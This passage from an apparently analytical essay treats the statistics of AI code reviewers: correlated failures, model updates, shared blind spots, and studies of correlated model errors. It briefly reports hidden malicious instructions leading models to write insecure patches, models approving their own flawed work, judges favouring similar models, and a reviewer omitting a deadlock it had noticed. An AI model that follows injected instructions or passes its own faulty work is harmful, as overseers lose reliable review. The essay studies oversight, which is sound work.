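| 10,000 | 95.7% | 95.0% | 92.3% |
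| 30,000 | 99.3% | 97.9% | 92.7% |
| 100,000 | above 99.9% | 97.1% | 86.9% |
| 300,000 | above 99.9% | 81.8% | 47.3% |
| 1,000,000 | above 99.9% | 0.4% | 0.1% |

An assessor with a 5% doubt never reaches 95%, although 8,300 clean reviews were enough without the doubt.

A long clean record can reduce confidence in a reviewer by suggesting that its outcomes are correlated. If failures are independent, even an excellent reviewer that fails once in 100,000 reviews has only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of completing a million without a failure. If outcomes are perfectly correlated, the whole record amounts to one trial, which a reviewer with a failure rate slightly above 1 in 10,000 passes with a probability of about 0.9999. A million clean reviews therefore fit perfect correlation much better than independence. Salako and Zhao give two possible causes: the tests may all have been easy, or the method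 for judging whether outputs are correct may be missing failures. A company with a million clean AI reviews and no audits should suspect that it is missing failures.

Even a very small doubt about independence can matter when the required confidence is high. In the Salako and Zhao companion paper, an assessor sees 100,000 clean tests and wants an upper bound on the failure probability that holds with 99% confidence. Under independence, the bound is 4.7 in 100,000. If the assessor gives positive correlation a probability of 0.35%, the bound rises to 1 in 10, about 2,000 times as high. This happens because 99% confidence allows only 1% doubt. The long clean run reduces the weight on the favourable explanation by almost two-thirds but leaves the weight on perfect correlation unchanged, so an initial 0.35% is enough to reach that 1%.

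The method is arguably too harsh, because it treats "some positive correlation" as if it might be total. Correlation of a known and modest size weakens a clean record much less. In the Klotz model with λ = 0.2, a fifth of failures lead straight to another one, and a clean record loses only about a fifth of its value. This loss is much smaller than with ρ = 0.2 within clusters of 50, because correlation in the Klotz model dies out after a few reviews. The collapse in the table would also disappear if the assessor could rule out bursts averaging ten failures or more. A reviewer that just missed the target would then start new bursts more often than the excellent reviewer fails, so a long clean run would be less likely from it than from the excellent reviewer. The assessor therefore needs evidence about how long bursts last, which a record without failures does not contain.

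A few failures can therefore help, because they show that outcomes are not perfectly correlated. If they were, every trial would have failed. A long clean run after the failures can then raise confidence towards certainty. Salako and Zhao show this for self-driving cars, with a target of one fatal event per hundred million miles. Each extra failure greatly increases the mileage required, and consecutive failures increase it further. The result also depends on the prior. If the failures are few and isolated, and the assessor was initially at least as confident that outcomes were positively correlated as that the car had met its engineering goal, the guaranteed confidence stays at zero however long the clean run.

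A clean record justifies more confidence in software that might have no faults at all, because a faultless program would produce a clean run of any length. If an assessor is 70% confident that a simple nuclear protection system is faultless, and assigns a 5% probability to positive correlation, the guaranteed confidence rises towards 93% as the clean run grows, and stays there. As before, this doesn't apply to an AI reviewer.

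### When the model, the prompt or the work changes

The Klotz model assumes that the failure rate and the correlation stay fixed, and Salako and Zhao say it cannot represent software updates. Replacing an AI reviewer's model, editing its prompt or giving it a new tool breaks its record. So does a change in the work, such as when the reviewer moves to another repository or a new model starts writing the code.

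Counting changes instead of reviews shows the size of the problem. Suppose a company has updated its reviewer ten times, and each new version has worked well. The company has ten trials of whether an update will spoil the reviewer. The 95% upper bound on the chance that the next update will spoil it is 26%, whether each version handled a thousand reviews or a million.

Companies replace a model because they expect the new one to be better, and that expectation ought to count for something. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, calculated how much. They considered an assessor who has some confidence in an old system and is also confident, to a degree *c*, that the new system is no worse. If α is the assessor's doubt that the old system's failure rate is at most *p*, then before anyone tests the new system, its expected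 failure rate could be as high as

$$1-(c-\alpha)(1-p)$$

provided that *c* is larger than α. For instance, an assessor may be 99% sure that the old system fails at most once in 1,000 demands and 90% sure that the new one is no worse. Both beliefs might be true together with a probability of only 89%. In the remaining 11% of cases nothing that the assessor has said rules out a system that fails every time, so the expected failure rate could be 11%.

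Testing quickly removes most of this pessimism, as the following worst-case expected failure rates show. They assume that the tests are independent.

| Confidence that the new system is no worse | Before testing | After 10 clean tests | After 1,000 | After 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 11.1% | 0.51% | 0.104% | 0.100% |
| 99% | 2.1% | 0.17% | 0.101% | 0.100% |
| 100% | 1.1% | 0.14% | 0.100% | 0.100% |

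The old record is most useful when the new system has had few tests. After ten clean tests, an assessor with a uniform prior and no history would expect a failure rate of 1 in 12, or 8.3%, while an assessor with the history and 90% confidence in the improvement can claim 0.51%. By 1,000 tests, the degree of confidence in the improvement makes almost no difference, so the assessor is relying mostly on tests of the new system, which the company hoped to avoid.

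Further testing can't take the estimate below 0.1%. The assessor said only that the old system fails at most once in 1,000 demands and that the new one is no worse. In the worst case consistent with both claims, each system fails exactly once in 1,000 demands. To get a lower estimate, the assessor has to say something more specific about how reliable the old system might have been.

Suppose the assessor has a full set of beliefs about the old system and is certain that the new one is no worse. Littlewood and colleagues prove that using those beliefs unchanged as the prior for the new system is still too optimistic. In one of their examples, the old system's expected failure rate is about 1 in 1,000. After 100,000 clean tests of the new system, this prior gives an expected failure rate of about 9 in a million, but the worst case consistent with the same beliefs is 26 in a million. The worst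 case is higher because the new system might be better than the old one only if the old one was bad. Clean tests then show that the new system isn't bad, but they give less reason than one would expect to believe that it is very good.

The result depends on *c*, and Littlewood and colleagues did not know of any practitioner who had put a number on it. They describe several ways an apparent improvement can fail. A programmer who fixes one bug can introduce another. A new component can also meet its specification better than the old one and still make the whole system worse, if the specification is wrong about what the system needs. The same could happen when a company upgrades its AI reviewer, because a model that scores higher on coding tests may still be worse at reviewing. It may respond differently to a prompt that engineers tuned for its predecessor, or leave out suspicions that the old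 model would have reported.

Littlewood and colleagues point out that the mathematics for two systems in one environment also describes one system in two environments. In the second case, *c* is the confidence that the new environment is no more demanding than the old one. This confidence is often hard to justify for AI reviewers, because the most important change in their environment has been in who writes the code.

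### When author and reviewer find the same things hard

Call each piece of work an item *x*. Let *a*(*x*) be the probability that the author makes a harmful error on it, and *r*(*x*) the probability that the reviewer misses the error. Suppose that for any particular item, whether the reviewer slips is independent of whether the author did. The probability that an error escapes on that item is then *a*(*x*)*r*(*x*). The escape rate over all the work, writing E for the average over items, is

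$$E[a\,r] = E[a]\,E[r] + \mathrm{Cov}(a,r)$$

The covariance, Cov(*a*, *r*), is positive if the author and the reviewer tend to do badly on the same items and negative if one tends to do well where the other does badly. Multiplying the author's average error rate by the reviewer's average miss rate leaves it out.

Suppose 90% of items are easy. On these the author errs 1% of the time, and the reviewer misses 10% of the errors. On the hard 10%, the author errs 41% of the time and the reviewer misses 60%. The author's average error rate is 5% and the reviewer's average miss rate is 15%, which suggests an escape rate of 0.75%. But the actual rate is

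$$0.9 \times 0.01 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.41 \times 0.6 = 2.55\%$$

which is 3.4 times as high. The reviewer's recall looks like 85% if testers spread defects evenly over the items, but it catches only 49% of the errors that this author actually makes. About 96% of the escapes come from the hard tenth of the work. If the reviewer became perfect on the easy items, the escape rate would fall only to 2.46%.

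If the same reviewer checks a different author, who also errs 5% of the time but is equally likely to err on every item, the covariance is zero and the escape rate is 0.75%. If a company gathers a record while people with evenly spread errors write the code, and then switches to a model that errs most on the items where the reviewer is most likely to miss errors, escapes more than triple, even though the reviewer and the average quality of the code stay the same.

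A record gathered on the current author and mix of work already includes the covariance, because it is a count of actual escapes. An assessor who applied the rule of three to that record and then corrected for a shared blind spot would count the covariance twice. The covariance needs separate attention when someone calculates an escape rate from two separate measurements, changes the author, or moves to harder work. With the numbers above, 500 easy items would produce no escapes 61% of the time, while 500 items from the full mix would produce about 13 on average.

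Shared blind spots can also keep misses out of the record. Suppose the company audits approved changes by running the same reviewer again. The second pass would find only 42% of the escapes, even though the reviewer's average recall is 85%, because most of what got through the first time was hard for it to catch.

### Where the covariance result comes from

This way of thinking comes from research on separately written versions of one program that vote on the answer, the arrangement that Butler and Finelli examined. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, asked whether versions written independently would also fail independently. They imagined a large population of programmers and let *d*(*x*) be the share of them whose program would fail on input *x*. If we pick two programs at random, the probability that both fail on a random input is

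$$E[d^2] = (E[d])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(d)$$

The variance, Var(*d*), measures how much difficulty differs between inputs. It is zero only if all inputs that occur are equally hard. Otherwise it is positive, and even programmers who never communicate will write programs that tend to fail together. Eckhardt and Lee explain this with two identical coins. Each lands tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails 26% of the time instead of 25%, although neither coin affects the other.

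When failures are rare, joint failures can exceed the rate that independence predicts by a much larger factor. Eckhardt and Lee had no data on how difficult real inputs are, so they made up a distribution they thought reasonable. In it, almost 99% of inputs cause no program to fail, and only a tenth of programs fail on the hardest inputs. A single program fails on about 200 inputs in a million. Two programs fail together on about 6 in a million, which is about 145 times the 0.04 that independence predicts. A majority vote needs 17 programs, not the five that independence predicts, to get its failure rate below one in a billion.

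Adding versions can even make a majority vote less reliable, because on an input where more than half of all programs fail, a larger vote is more likely to give the wrong answer. The same applies to a panel of AI reviewers running on one model. If the model misses a particular defect on 60% of attempts, independently each time, one reviewer catches it 40% of the time, but a majority of five catches it only 32% of the time. If a single objection were enough to block the change, the five would catch the defect 92% of the time, but they would also raise more false alarms.

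An author and a reviewer built on the same model resemble Eckhardt and Lee's two programs, if code that is hard to write correctly is also hard to check. Eckhardt and Lee's result may underestimate how often such a pair fails together, because it assumes that the two fail independently on each item. A reviewer that reads the author's explanation of the code could adopt the author's mistake.

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, generalised the model to teams that deliberately use different methods. An input that is hard under one method may be easy under another, so each method gets its own difficulty function. The variance then becomes a covariance, which can be negative. They show that using different methods makes joint failure less likely, and could in theory make it less likely than if the versions failed independently.

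Three possible reviewers of the author in the earlier example show how much this can matter:

| Reviewer | Misses on easy items | Misses on hard items | Average miss rate | Escape rate if independent | Actual escape rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares the author's weakness | 10% | 60% | 15% | 0.75% | 2.55% |
| Equally good everywhere | 20% | 20% | 20% | 1.00% | 1.00% |
| Strong where the author is weak | 20% | 10% | 19% | 0.95% | 0.59% |

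A company that chose by average miss rate would pick the reviewer that lets through the most errors.

### Whether diversity works for finding faults

Littlewood and Miller modelled the writing of programs. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues applied the model to finding faults in an existing program, which is closer to review, in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (2000). They concede that separately written programs may rarely achieve negative covariance in practice, but find the benefits of diversity more plausible for fault-finding, where one method can target what another overlooks.

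Applying the same method twice provably never does better than independence predicts, and does worse whenever some faults are harder to find than others. A second pass by the reviewer that shares the author's weakness would cut escapes from 2.55% to 1.49%. A second pass by the reviewer that is equally good everywhere would instead cut them to 0.51%, even though its average miss rate is higher.

To illustrate the model, Littlewood and colleagues used an earlier experiment on railway signalling software. Psychologists had trained computer science students either to check code by reading it or to test it by running it. The students then examined two programs, each containing eight faults taken from real signalling work. After exclusions, 27 checkers and 36 testers remained. Some faults were hard for one group and easy for the other. In the second program, 94% of testers but only 15% of checkers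 missed one fault, while 81% of checkers and 28% of testers missed another.

| Program | Checking alone misses | Testing alone misses | Checking twice misses | Checking and testing would miss if independent | Checking and testing miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 41.2% | 47.2% | 23.5% | 19.4% | 19.9% |
| Second | 44.0% | 49.3% | 25.3% | 21.7% | 17.9% |

The covariance was slightly positive for the first program and clearly negative for the second. For both programs, combining the methods beat checking twice, although testing was the weaker method by itself. Diversity can therefore be worthwhile even without a negative covariance. Nor does a negative covariance guarantee that diversity is the better choice, since two passes of a much better method can beat a mixture.

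The evidence is thin because the experiment covered only sixteen faults and its participants were students. The combined figures also come from multiplying the two groups' miss rates for each fault, which assumes that a checker and a tester working on the same program would miss any given fault independently. The experiment does show that the covariance between two methods can change sign from one program to the next, so a company that measures it on one codebase can't assume the same value on another.

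Littlewood and colleagues offer a rule for cases where nobody has measured the covariance. If two methods would be equally effective when applied twice, using each once is better than using either twice, provided some faults are harder for one method to find than for the other. With several comparable methods, the best approach is to spread the effort as evenly as possible. They also show that these results hold when each fault is weighted by how often it causes a failure. The weighting matters because two reviewers may complement each other on the many trivial defects but both miss the few dangerous ones, and an unweighted count would make that pair look better than it is.

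According to the theory, an AI reviewer is more useful if it works differently from the author, for example because it comes from another model family or is a tool that runs the code. But the theory doesn't show how different two models are, and models from separate developers may still find the same items hard. These differences can also shrink. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how debugging several versions of a program makes each version more reliable but may also make them more alike. Likewise, if a company trains its AI author and reviewer on the same list of past bugs, both may improve on those bugs, but they may also become more likely to share the errors that remain.

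## Experiments on whether AI models miss the same errors

Eckhardt and Lee had to invent their numbers for how often separately written programs fail together. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), counted joint failures in real programs. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program from the same specification. Each program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students worked separately, and each program had to pass 200 random tests before it counted as finished. Every program got a different set of tests, because a common set might have filtered out common faults. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million new inputs and compared the outputs with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

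Most of the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and only four failed on more than one input in a thousand. If the programs had failed independently at those rates, two or more would have failed together on about 127 of the million inputs. They did so on 1,255, and on two of those inputs eight programs failed at once. One program failed on 323 inputs and a program from the other university failed on 936, including all 323 of the first program's failures. If the two had failed independently, they would have been expected to share 0.3 failures.

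Knight and Leveson traced the failures to 45 faults, about half of which involved two or more programs. For example, several students checked whether three points lie on a straight line by testing whether the angle between them was zero, forgetting that it can also be 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson suggested two explanations for such faults other than the specification. Some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, or compilers and tests may catch one-off slips and leave behind misconceptions that many people share. If the second explanation is right, errors that survive until review are more likely than average to be shared.

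The experiment tested versions of one small program and found that their failures were not statistically independent. Knight and Leveson did not conclude that running several versions is useless. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* describes the experiment as a test of one aspect of the method, whether failures are independent.

### How often language models give the same wrong answer

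Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked for the same pattern in more than 350 language models. Most of their data came from two public leaderboards that record models' answers to multiple-choice questions. For every pair of models, they calculated how often the two picked the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong. On Stanford's HELM leaderboard, the average was 60%, while random choice among the wrong answers would give 33%. On a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

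Models from the same developer agreed more, by 6.6 percentage points on the Hugging Face leaderboard, and so did models with the same base architecture, by 7.6. But the errors of accurate models were also more similar than those of inaccurate ones, even across different developers and architectures. Mistakes in the answer keys might explain part of this trend. Good models will be marked wrong together on questions where the key is wrong, and the better the models are, the larger the share of their counted errors that will come from these questions.

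The 60% figure from Kim and colleagues measures how often two models gave the same answer on questions that both got wrong, so it doesn't mean that a reviewer misses 60% of the author's errors. Two models could give the same wrong answer every time they both err, yet both err on very few questions. In code review, a reviewer can also approve a faulty change without having made the author's mistake, for example by not reading the relevant file.

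Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that counts all the questions and corrects for accuracy. Two very accurate models agree on most questions simply because both are right, so the measure takes the agreement observed and subtracts what two independent models of the same accuracy would show. It then divides by the largest excess possible:

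$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{observed}} - c_{\text{expected}}}{1 - c_{\text{expected}}}$$

Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If they were independent, they would both be right on 64% of questions and would choose the same wrong answer on another 0.2 × 0.2 / 3, or 1.3%, which makes 65.3% in total. If they actually agree on 75%, then κ is (0.75 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.28. A value of 0 means that the models agree no more than independent models would, and 1 means that they always agree. (Goel and colleagues use the probabilities that the models assign to each option, so a narrow preference counts for less than a confident one.)

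In one study, researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in the same group. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes were. Mistakes were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so the trend probably isn't just a result of accurate models having only hard questions left to get wrong. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, as AI code reviewers are.

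Both studies used models that are now well out of date. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested newer ones on grading work against written criteria, a task closer to review. They compared ordinary language models, which reason before they answer, with "decision models", which return only a probability for each permitted answer. Despite this difference, when the decision model Jev was confidently wrong, the language models gave the same wrong verdict 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. For another decision model, the figures were 86.5% and 48%. The developers' more expensive models repeated these errors too.

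A rating counts as wrong here if it differs from the human graders' rating. On most of the rating scales, both Jev and the language models gave lower marks than the human graders did. The graders may have followed an unwritten convention about how generous to be, which no model could have known. Missing that convention would be a shared error in a sense, but a different kind from overlooking a security hole.

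### Accuracy often matters more than difference

These measures show that models err together more than chance would have it. They don't show how much a company would gain by choosing a less similar reviewer. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, address this by splitting shared error into two parts. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the rates at which two models accept false claims, and ρ the correlation between their errors. The rate at which both accept the same false claim is

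$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}\sqrt{p_2(1-p_2)}$$

The product *p*₁*p*₂ is what the total would be if the errors were independent. The rest is the covariance from the previous section, written in terms of the correlation ρ. A different reviewer may lower ρ, but if it is less accurate, *p*₂ rises and the total can increase.

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models from five families on five sets of true and false claims. A model family is a group of models from one developer that share much of their design and training. For most comparisons, the researchers used probes instead of the models' written answers. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict from a model's internal activity whether a claim is true. With one type of probe, the average correlation was 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for two from different families. But the share of false claims that both accepted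 was only slightly lower for models from different families, at 8.9% compared with 9.8%. With another type of probe, the correlation was also lower for models from different families (0.35 compared with 0.42), but the share of false claims that both accepted was higher (8.9% compared with 8.4%).

The rise came from two families that contained just one model each. Those models were less accurate than average, which made cross-family pairs look worse. After Gorbett and colleagues removed them, pairing models from different families gained about one percentage point with the first probe and nothing with the second. Individual pairs varied far more, from 0.5% to 29%, so a company would learn more by testing the pair it intends to use than by checking who made the models.

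An example shows why the gain is small. Suppose the author model is wrong on 20% of claims, and use the correlations that Gorbett and colleagues measured with the first probe:

| Reviewer | Reviewer's error rate | Correlation with author | Both wrong | Share of author's errors that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same family, equally accurate | 20% | 0.36 | 9.8% | 49% |
| Different family, equally accurate | 20% | 0.26 | 8.2% | 41% |
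| Different family, less accurate | 30% | 0.26 | 10.8% | 54% |
| Same family, more accurate | 10% | 0.36 | 6.3% | 32% |

The less accurate reviewer from another family lets through more errors than the reviewer from the author's own family. The best of the four is the more accurate one, despite its higher correlation.

I would not carry these numbers over to code review directly, if only because the models judged isolated claims with reasoning switched off.

 

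Gorbett and colleagues note that errors may correlate more strongly when one model judges text that another has written.

### Three reasons why a model may pass its own mistakes

When a model reviews code that it wrote, shared training is the hardest problem to remove. A model that never learned a rule may break it when writing and overlook the breach when reviewing, even with no sign of who wrote the code. If the reviewer also reads the conversation in which the code was written, it can adopt the writer's assumptions. It may also rate the code more highly because it produced it. A new session removes the shared context, and perhaps the favouritism, but not the shared training.

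Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested whether models favour their own work by presenting the same work to the reviewer in different ways. They had ten models write code patches or take actions on a computer, then rate how correct or risky the result was. Sometimes the model gave its rating in the same conversation, either straight after doing the work or in its next reply. In the comparison condition, the same work was presented in a new conversation as a user's submission.

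Khullar and colleagues measured how well a model's ratings of code patches separated those that passed the project's tests from those that failed. When the model rated patches in a new conversation, a randomly chosen passing patch outscored a randomly chosen failing one 99% of the time. This fell to 89% when the model rated its patch in the reply that contained it, mainly because it gave failing patches higher ratings. In another experiment, they hid malicious instructions in the code that the models were working on, and kept the cases in which a model had followed the instructions and written an insecure patch. In one setting, models were five times as likely to approve such a patch if it was part of the same conversation.

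Explicitly telling a model that it had written the patch usually made a difference of less than half a point on a ten-point scale. More reasoning did not consistently help either. The effect came from the work appearing in the conversation as the model's own earlier output, and it mostly disappeared in coding tasks when another model had written the patch. A company that tests its reviewer on a fixed set of other people's code could therefore measure 99% in testing but get 89% in use.

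To apply the remedy, a developer only has to move the work into a new conversation. Khullar and colleagues used simple tasks, and they don't know how large the effect is in long agent sessions. Some evidence also suggests that context matters less for other kinds of error. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared reviews by the authoring model in its original session with reviews in a new one. On F1, a score that combines precision and recall, the new session scored 28.6% and the original 27.1%, which is not a significant difference. But Song planted the errors after the model finished writing, so they were not the model's own.

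AI judges can favour other models' work as well as their own. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark other models' free-text answers without an answer key. Each judge gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family marked a small Qwen model right 71% of the time and a larger Llama model 67%, although the Llama model scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions, by 51% to 41%. This can happen even if the judge doesn't recognise a related model, because a judge that would make the same error will mark it as correct.

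### Reviewing code by the same model

Measuring how much shared training matters in code review requires reviews in fresh sessions, on code from more than one author. OpenAI's comparison includes human-written and model-written code but only one reviewer. As the first section described, engineers acted on the reviewer's comments less often when its own model had written the code, and the reviewer found fewer of the known bugs in that code. Trębacz and colleagues also reduced the computation the reviewer could use, and recall fell faster on model-written code than on human-written code.

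Testing a reviewer from another model family on the same two sets of code would help distinguish a shared blind spot from code that is simply harder to review. The test also probably understates any blind spot that persists from one model to the next. Its known bugs came from human-confirmed comments by an earlier OpenAI reviewer, so it leaves out bugs that both generations miss.

*Models are worse at reviewing their own code* (Caridad, 2026) is a study by Greptile, which sells AI code review. Caridad collected 500 pull requests written by Anthropic's Claude Code and 500 by OpenAI's Codex. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each reviewed every pull request three times. A language model then compared their comments with about 1,500 comments on verified bugs, and Caridad calculated what share of the severe bugs each reviewer had found.

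Caridad writes that both models found more bugs in the other's code than in their own. The chart gives four recall figures, in the order 60.0%, 62.0%, 53.7% and 50.5%, but does not make clear which reviewer and whose code each one refers to. Caridad's claim can be true only if the two higher figures are for reviews of the other model's code and the two lower ones are for reviews of the model's own code. The average gap is then about 9 points. If the figures instead follow the order of the chart's labels, Opus found 60.0% of the bugs in Claude's code and GPT found 62.0%, while in Codex's code Opus found 53.7% and GPT 50.5%. On that reading, Opus did better on its own code than on Codex's, and the average gap is only 2.6 points.

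Caridad's explanation is that each model tends to introduce the kinds of bug it tends to miss, and the figures for separate kinds of bug give this some support. Missing behaviour made up 35% of the bugs in Claude's code and 24% of those in Codex's, and Opus caught 63% of these bugs while GPT caught 69%. But such differences account for very little of the gap. If each reviewer's recall on each kind of bug is weighted by how common that kind was, the predicted difference between the two reviewers is only about half a point on either set of code. If the gap is really 9 points, most of it must come from differences within the categories, such as which security bugs a model writes and which it notices.

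Greptile has a commercial interest in the result, since it built a feature that detects which model wrote a pull request and sends it to the other model for review. Caridad gives no margins of error. Still, the model that didn't write the code does better on either reading of the chart, and the design accounts for the possibility that one set of code is harder than the other.

Some of the misses were errors the model had found but not reported. In one example, GPT-5.5 identified a deadlock (two processes waiting for each other forever) while reasoning but left it out of the review. OpenAI instructs the model in its review tool to limit noise, and recall recovered when Caridad asked the model for seven to ten comments per review. Replacing the reviewer would not address the cause of such misses.

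### Adding a review by a different model

In the main experiment, Song tested what a company should do with a second review. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote ten programs, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Five errors were then planted in each of these 30 pieces, for a total of 150. Song ran 900 review sessions under ten conditions, using Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

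Two reviews in fresh sessions by the model that wrote the work found 64 of the 150 errors (42.7%), while one review by that model and one by GPT-5.4 found 85 (56.7%). The difference is statistically significant, but it may have arisen because GPT-5.4 was a better reviewer of this material, rather than because it was a different model. A single GPT-5.4 review found 64 errors, as many as the two same-model reviews together. Song also compared the mixed pair with two GPT-5.4 reviews on the 29 pieces of work where all the sessions had succeeded. The mixed pair found 82 errors and the GPT-5.4 pair found 76, a difference that is not statistically significant.

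Other details also make the 14-point gain uncertain. It compares two pairs from particular runs. Across the other runs, mixed pairs found 44.7% to 56.7% of the errors, and same-model pairs found 30.0% to 42.7%. All the material was in Korean, and a program credited findings partly by matching Korean keywords. In the run behind the main result, the authoring model wrote 20 of its 30 reviews in English, so the program may have missed some of that model's correct findings.

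The models found somewhat different errors. Two sessions with the same model shared 52% to 62% of their findings, compared with 37% to 46% for sessions with different models. But the models' misses were not independent. The authoring model's review missed 94 errors and GPT-5.4's missed 86. If those misses had been independent, the two reviews would have missed about 54 of the same errors, but they missed 65.

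For code alone, the authoring model had the best F1 score of any reviewer, 40.7% against 37.2% for GPT-5.4. For tutorials, GPT-5.4 led by 42.1% to 24.5%. The code result seems to conflict with Greptile's because the two experiments measure different things. Greptile used bugs that the authoring model had made by itself, which are the kind a shared blind spot affects, while Song used planted errors. The authoring model's score on code also came more from raising fewer false alarms than from finding more errors.

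*A Single LLM Is an Incomplete Code Reviewer* (Stone, 2026) describes a software team that, in its ordinary work, had two to four models review each change separately. A person then decided which findings were real. In 18 pieces of work with 154 confirmed defects, 56.5% of the defects were each found by only one model. A model from a single developer found 33.6% of the defects on average, and models from two developers together found 57.1%.

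That jump exaggerates the benefit of a second developer because the averages count defects in work a model never reviewed as defects it missed. On the work they did review, all but one of the models found between 47% and 64% of the confirmed defects. The team also never ran the same model twice on the same code, so its results don't show how much of the gain would have come from any second review. Reviewers from the author's model family missed defects that others caught, but only they caught what Stone calls the most consequential defects.

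A weaker model from another developer may add nothing. In Song's experiment, Gemini 2.5 Flash found 20% of the errors per review, while the authoring model found 27%. Of the available reviewers, Flash also had the least overlap with the authoring model, which made it the most different by that measure. But a reviewer can have low overlap just because it finds few errors.

A weak reviewer also has trouble judging an author that knows more than it does. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for marking others, models more accurate than the marker scored too low, because their correct answers were marked wrong wherever the marker had erred. Reviewers similarly raise false alarms when they object to something real that they have never heard of. Song attributes 187 of the 1,995 false alarms from the other developers' models to such gaps in knowledge, and in 136 of them the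 reviewer claimed that an existing feature or tool did not exist. These false alarms were most common with Flash and least common with GPT-5.4.

A reviewer with a low average can still be useful if it finds defects that others miss. The weakest model in Stone's data, Gemini 3.1, found only six of the 39 defects in the work it reviewed, but it was the only model to find four of those six. Whether those four justify the time spent reading its reports depends on what the defects are. The team had already dropped the model by the time Stone did the analysis.

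### Whether AI review is circular

Some critics think the choice of reviewer matters less than what the reviewer has to compare the code with. Zietsman (2026) argues that AI review of AI-written code is circular unless there is an outside specification. Without one, the reviewer can only check the code against itself, with no access to what somebody wanted it to do. If the models that wrote and reviewed the code learned from similar data, they will also accept the same wrong code. A reviewer from another model family reduces the similarity but still has no information about the intended behaviour. Zietsman proposes writing executable specifications first, which are examples of required behaviour that a computer can check. For instance, given ten items and five per page, the last page must show items six to ten.

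Zietsman tested this on small functions, each with one planted bug. Without a specification, Claude reviewed five functions with textbook bugs, such as a wrong leap-year rule, and found every bug in all five attempts. So the argument fails for errors of this kind. A model has general knowledge, and the code's names, comments and structure give clues to its purpose. Reviewers in Song's experiment also did about as well without the original request as with it. GPT-5.4's F1 score was 32.3% with the request and 32.1% without.

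The argument has more support when correctness depends on a convention that can't be inferred from the code. One of Zietsman's functions calculated interest rates between two dates by a method that looks natural but is not the one bond markets use. Claude missed this in all five attempts and raised an unrelated concern about sorting. Another function swapped the fuel reserves that aviation rules require for jet and piston aircraft. Claude and OpenAI's Codex missed the swap every time, and Claude asserted that the swapped figures were the official ones, but Google's Gemini caught it every time. A function for medical billing broke a rule about which diagnosis codes may come first, and none of the four reviewing tools noticed in a total of 20 attempts.

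A different model can therefore fill a gap in the author's knowledge if it knows the missing rule. If no model knows the rule, it has to come from an outside source, which need not be executable. In an early version of the experiment, comments in the code stated the correct conventions. Zietsman removed those comments because Claude could find a bug by comparing the code with its comment. The experiment used only a handful of functions, chosen to illustrate the argument, so it shows that such gaps exist but not how common they are.

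Gorbett and colleagues prove a more general version of the point. Suppose two models judge the claims "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If both models accept both claims, they must share an error, which one can tell without knowing any arithmetic. But if both accept "larger" and reject "smaller", they are wrong without contradicting themselves, and no statistic calculated from their verdicts alone can distinguish this from agreement on the truth. On three of the datasets, between 8% and 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, while contradictions proved only that at least 2% to 11% were. Similarly, when two AI reviewers both approve a change, counting their approvals does not show whether they are both right or share an error.

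Checking code against a specification can still miss shared errors. Knight and Leveson's students all worked from one carefully prepared specification, and every program passed 200 tests with known answers, but the programs still had faults in common. Zietsman's executable specifications caught every planted bug, but Zietsman had written each one to target a known bug. A team that doesn't know where the bugs are has to think of the right examples in advance. If it asks the model that wrote the code to write them, the model will probably leave out the same cases it missed in the code.

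## Tests with planted or already known defects

A clean record contains no failures, so it gives only an upper bound on the failure rate. Testers can instead give the reviewer work with defects they already know about, count how many it catches and misses, and calculate its recall without waiting for missed defects to surface.

Suppose a reviewer checks 10,000 ordinary changes, of which about ten (0.1%) contain a harmful defect. Even if auditors read all 10,000 and found that the reviewer had caught all ten defects, its miss rate could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence. If it caught 300 out of 300 planted defects, the upper limit would be 1%. To find 300 defects in ordinary work, the company would need about 300,000 reviews and an audit of all of them.

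Most reviewers will miss a few. One that finds 285 of 300 has a measured recall of 95%, and the usual approximation for the 95% confidence interval is

$$0.95 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.95\times 0.05}{300}} = 0.95 \pm 0.025$$

Wilson's formula, which is more accurate, gives 91.9% to 96.9%. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, this reviewer would let through between three and eight harmful defects in 100,000 changes, whereas a clean record of 10,000 reviews is consistent with as many as about 30. The comparison assumes that the company knows its base rate and that the reviewer finds real defects as easily as planted ones.

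Results on planted defects can cluster too. If the 300 defects consist of ten kinds with 30 examples each, and outcomes within a kind are correlated at 0.2, they provide as much information as 44 independent defects. The interval then widens to between 84% and 99%. But the testers can estimate that correlation because they have 15 misses to examine.

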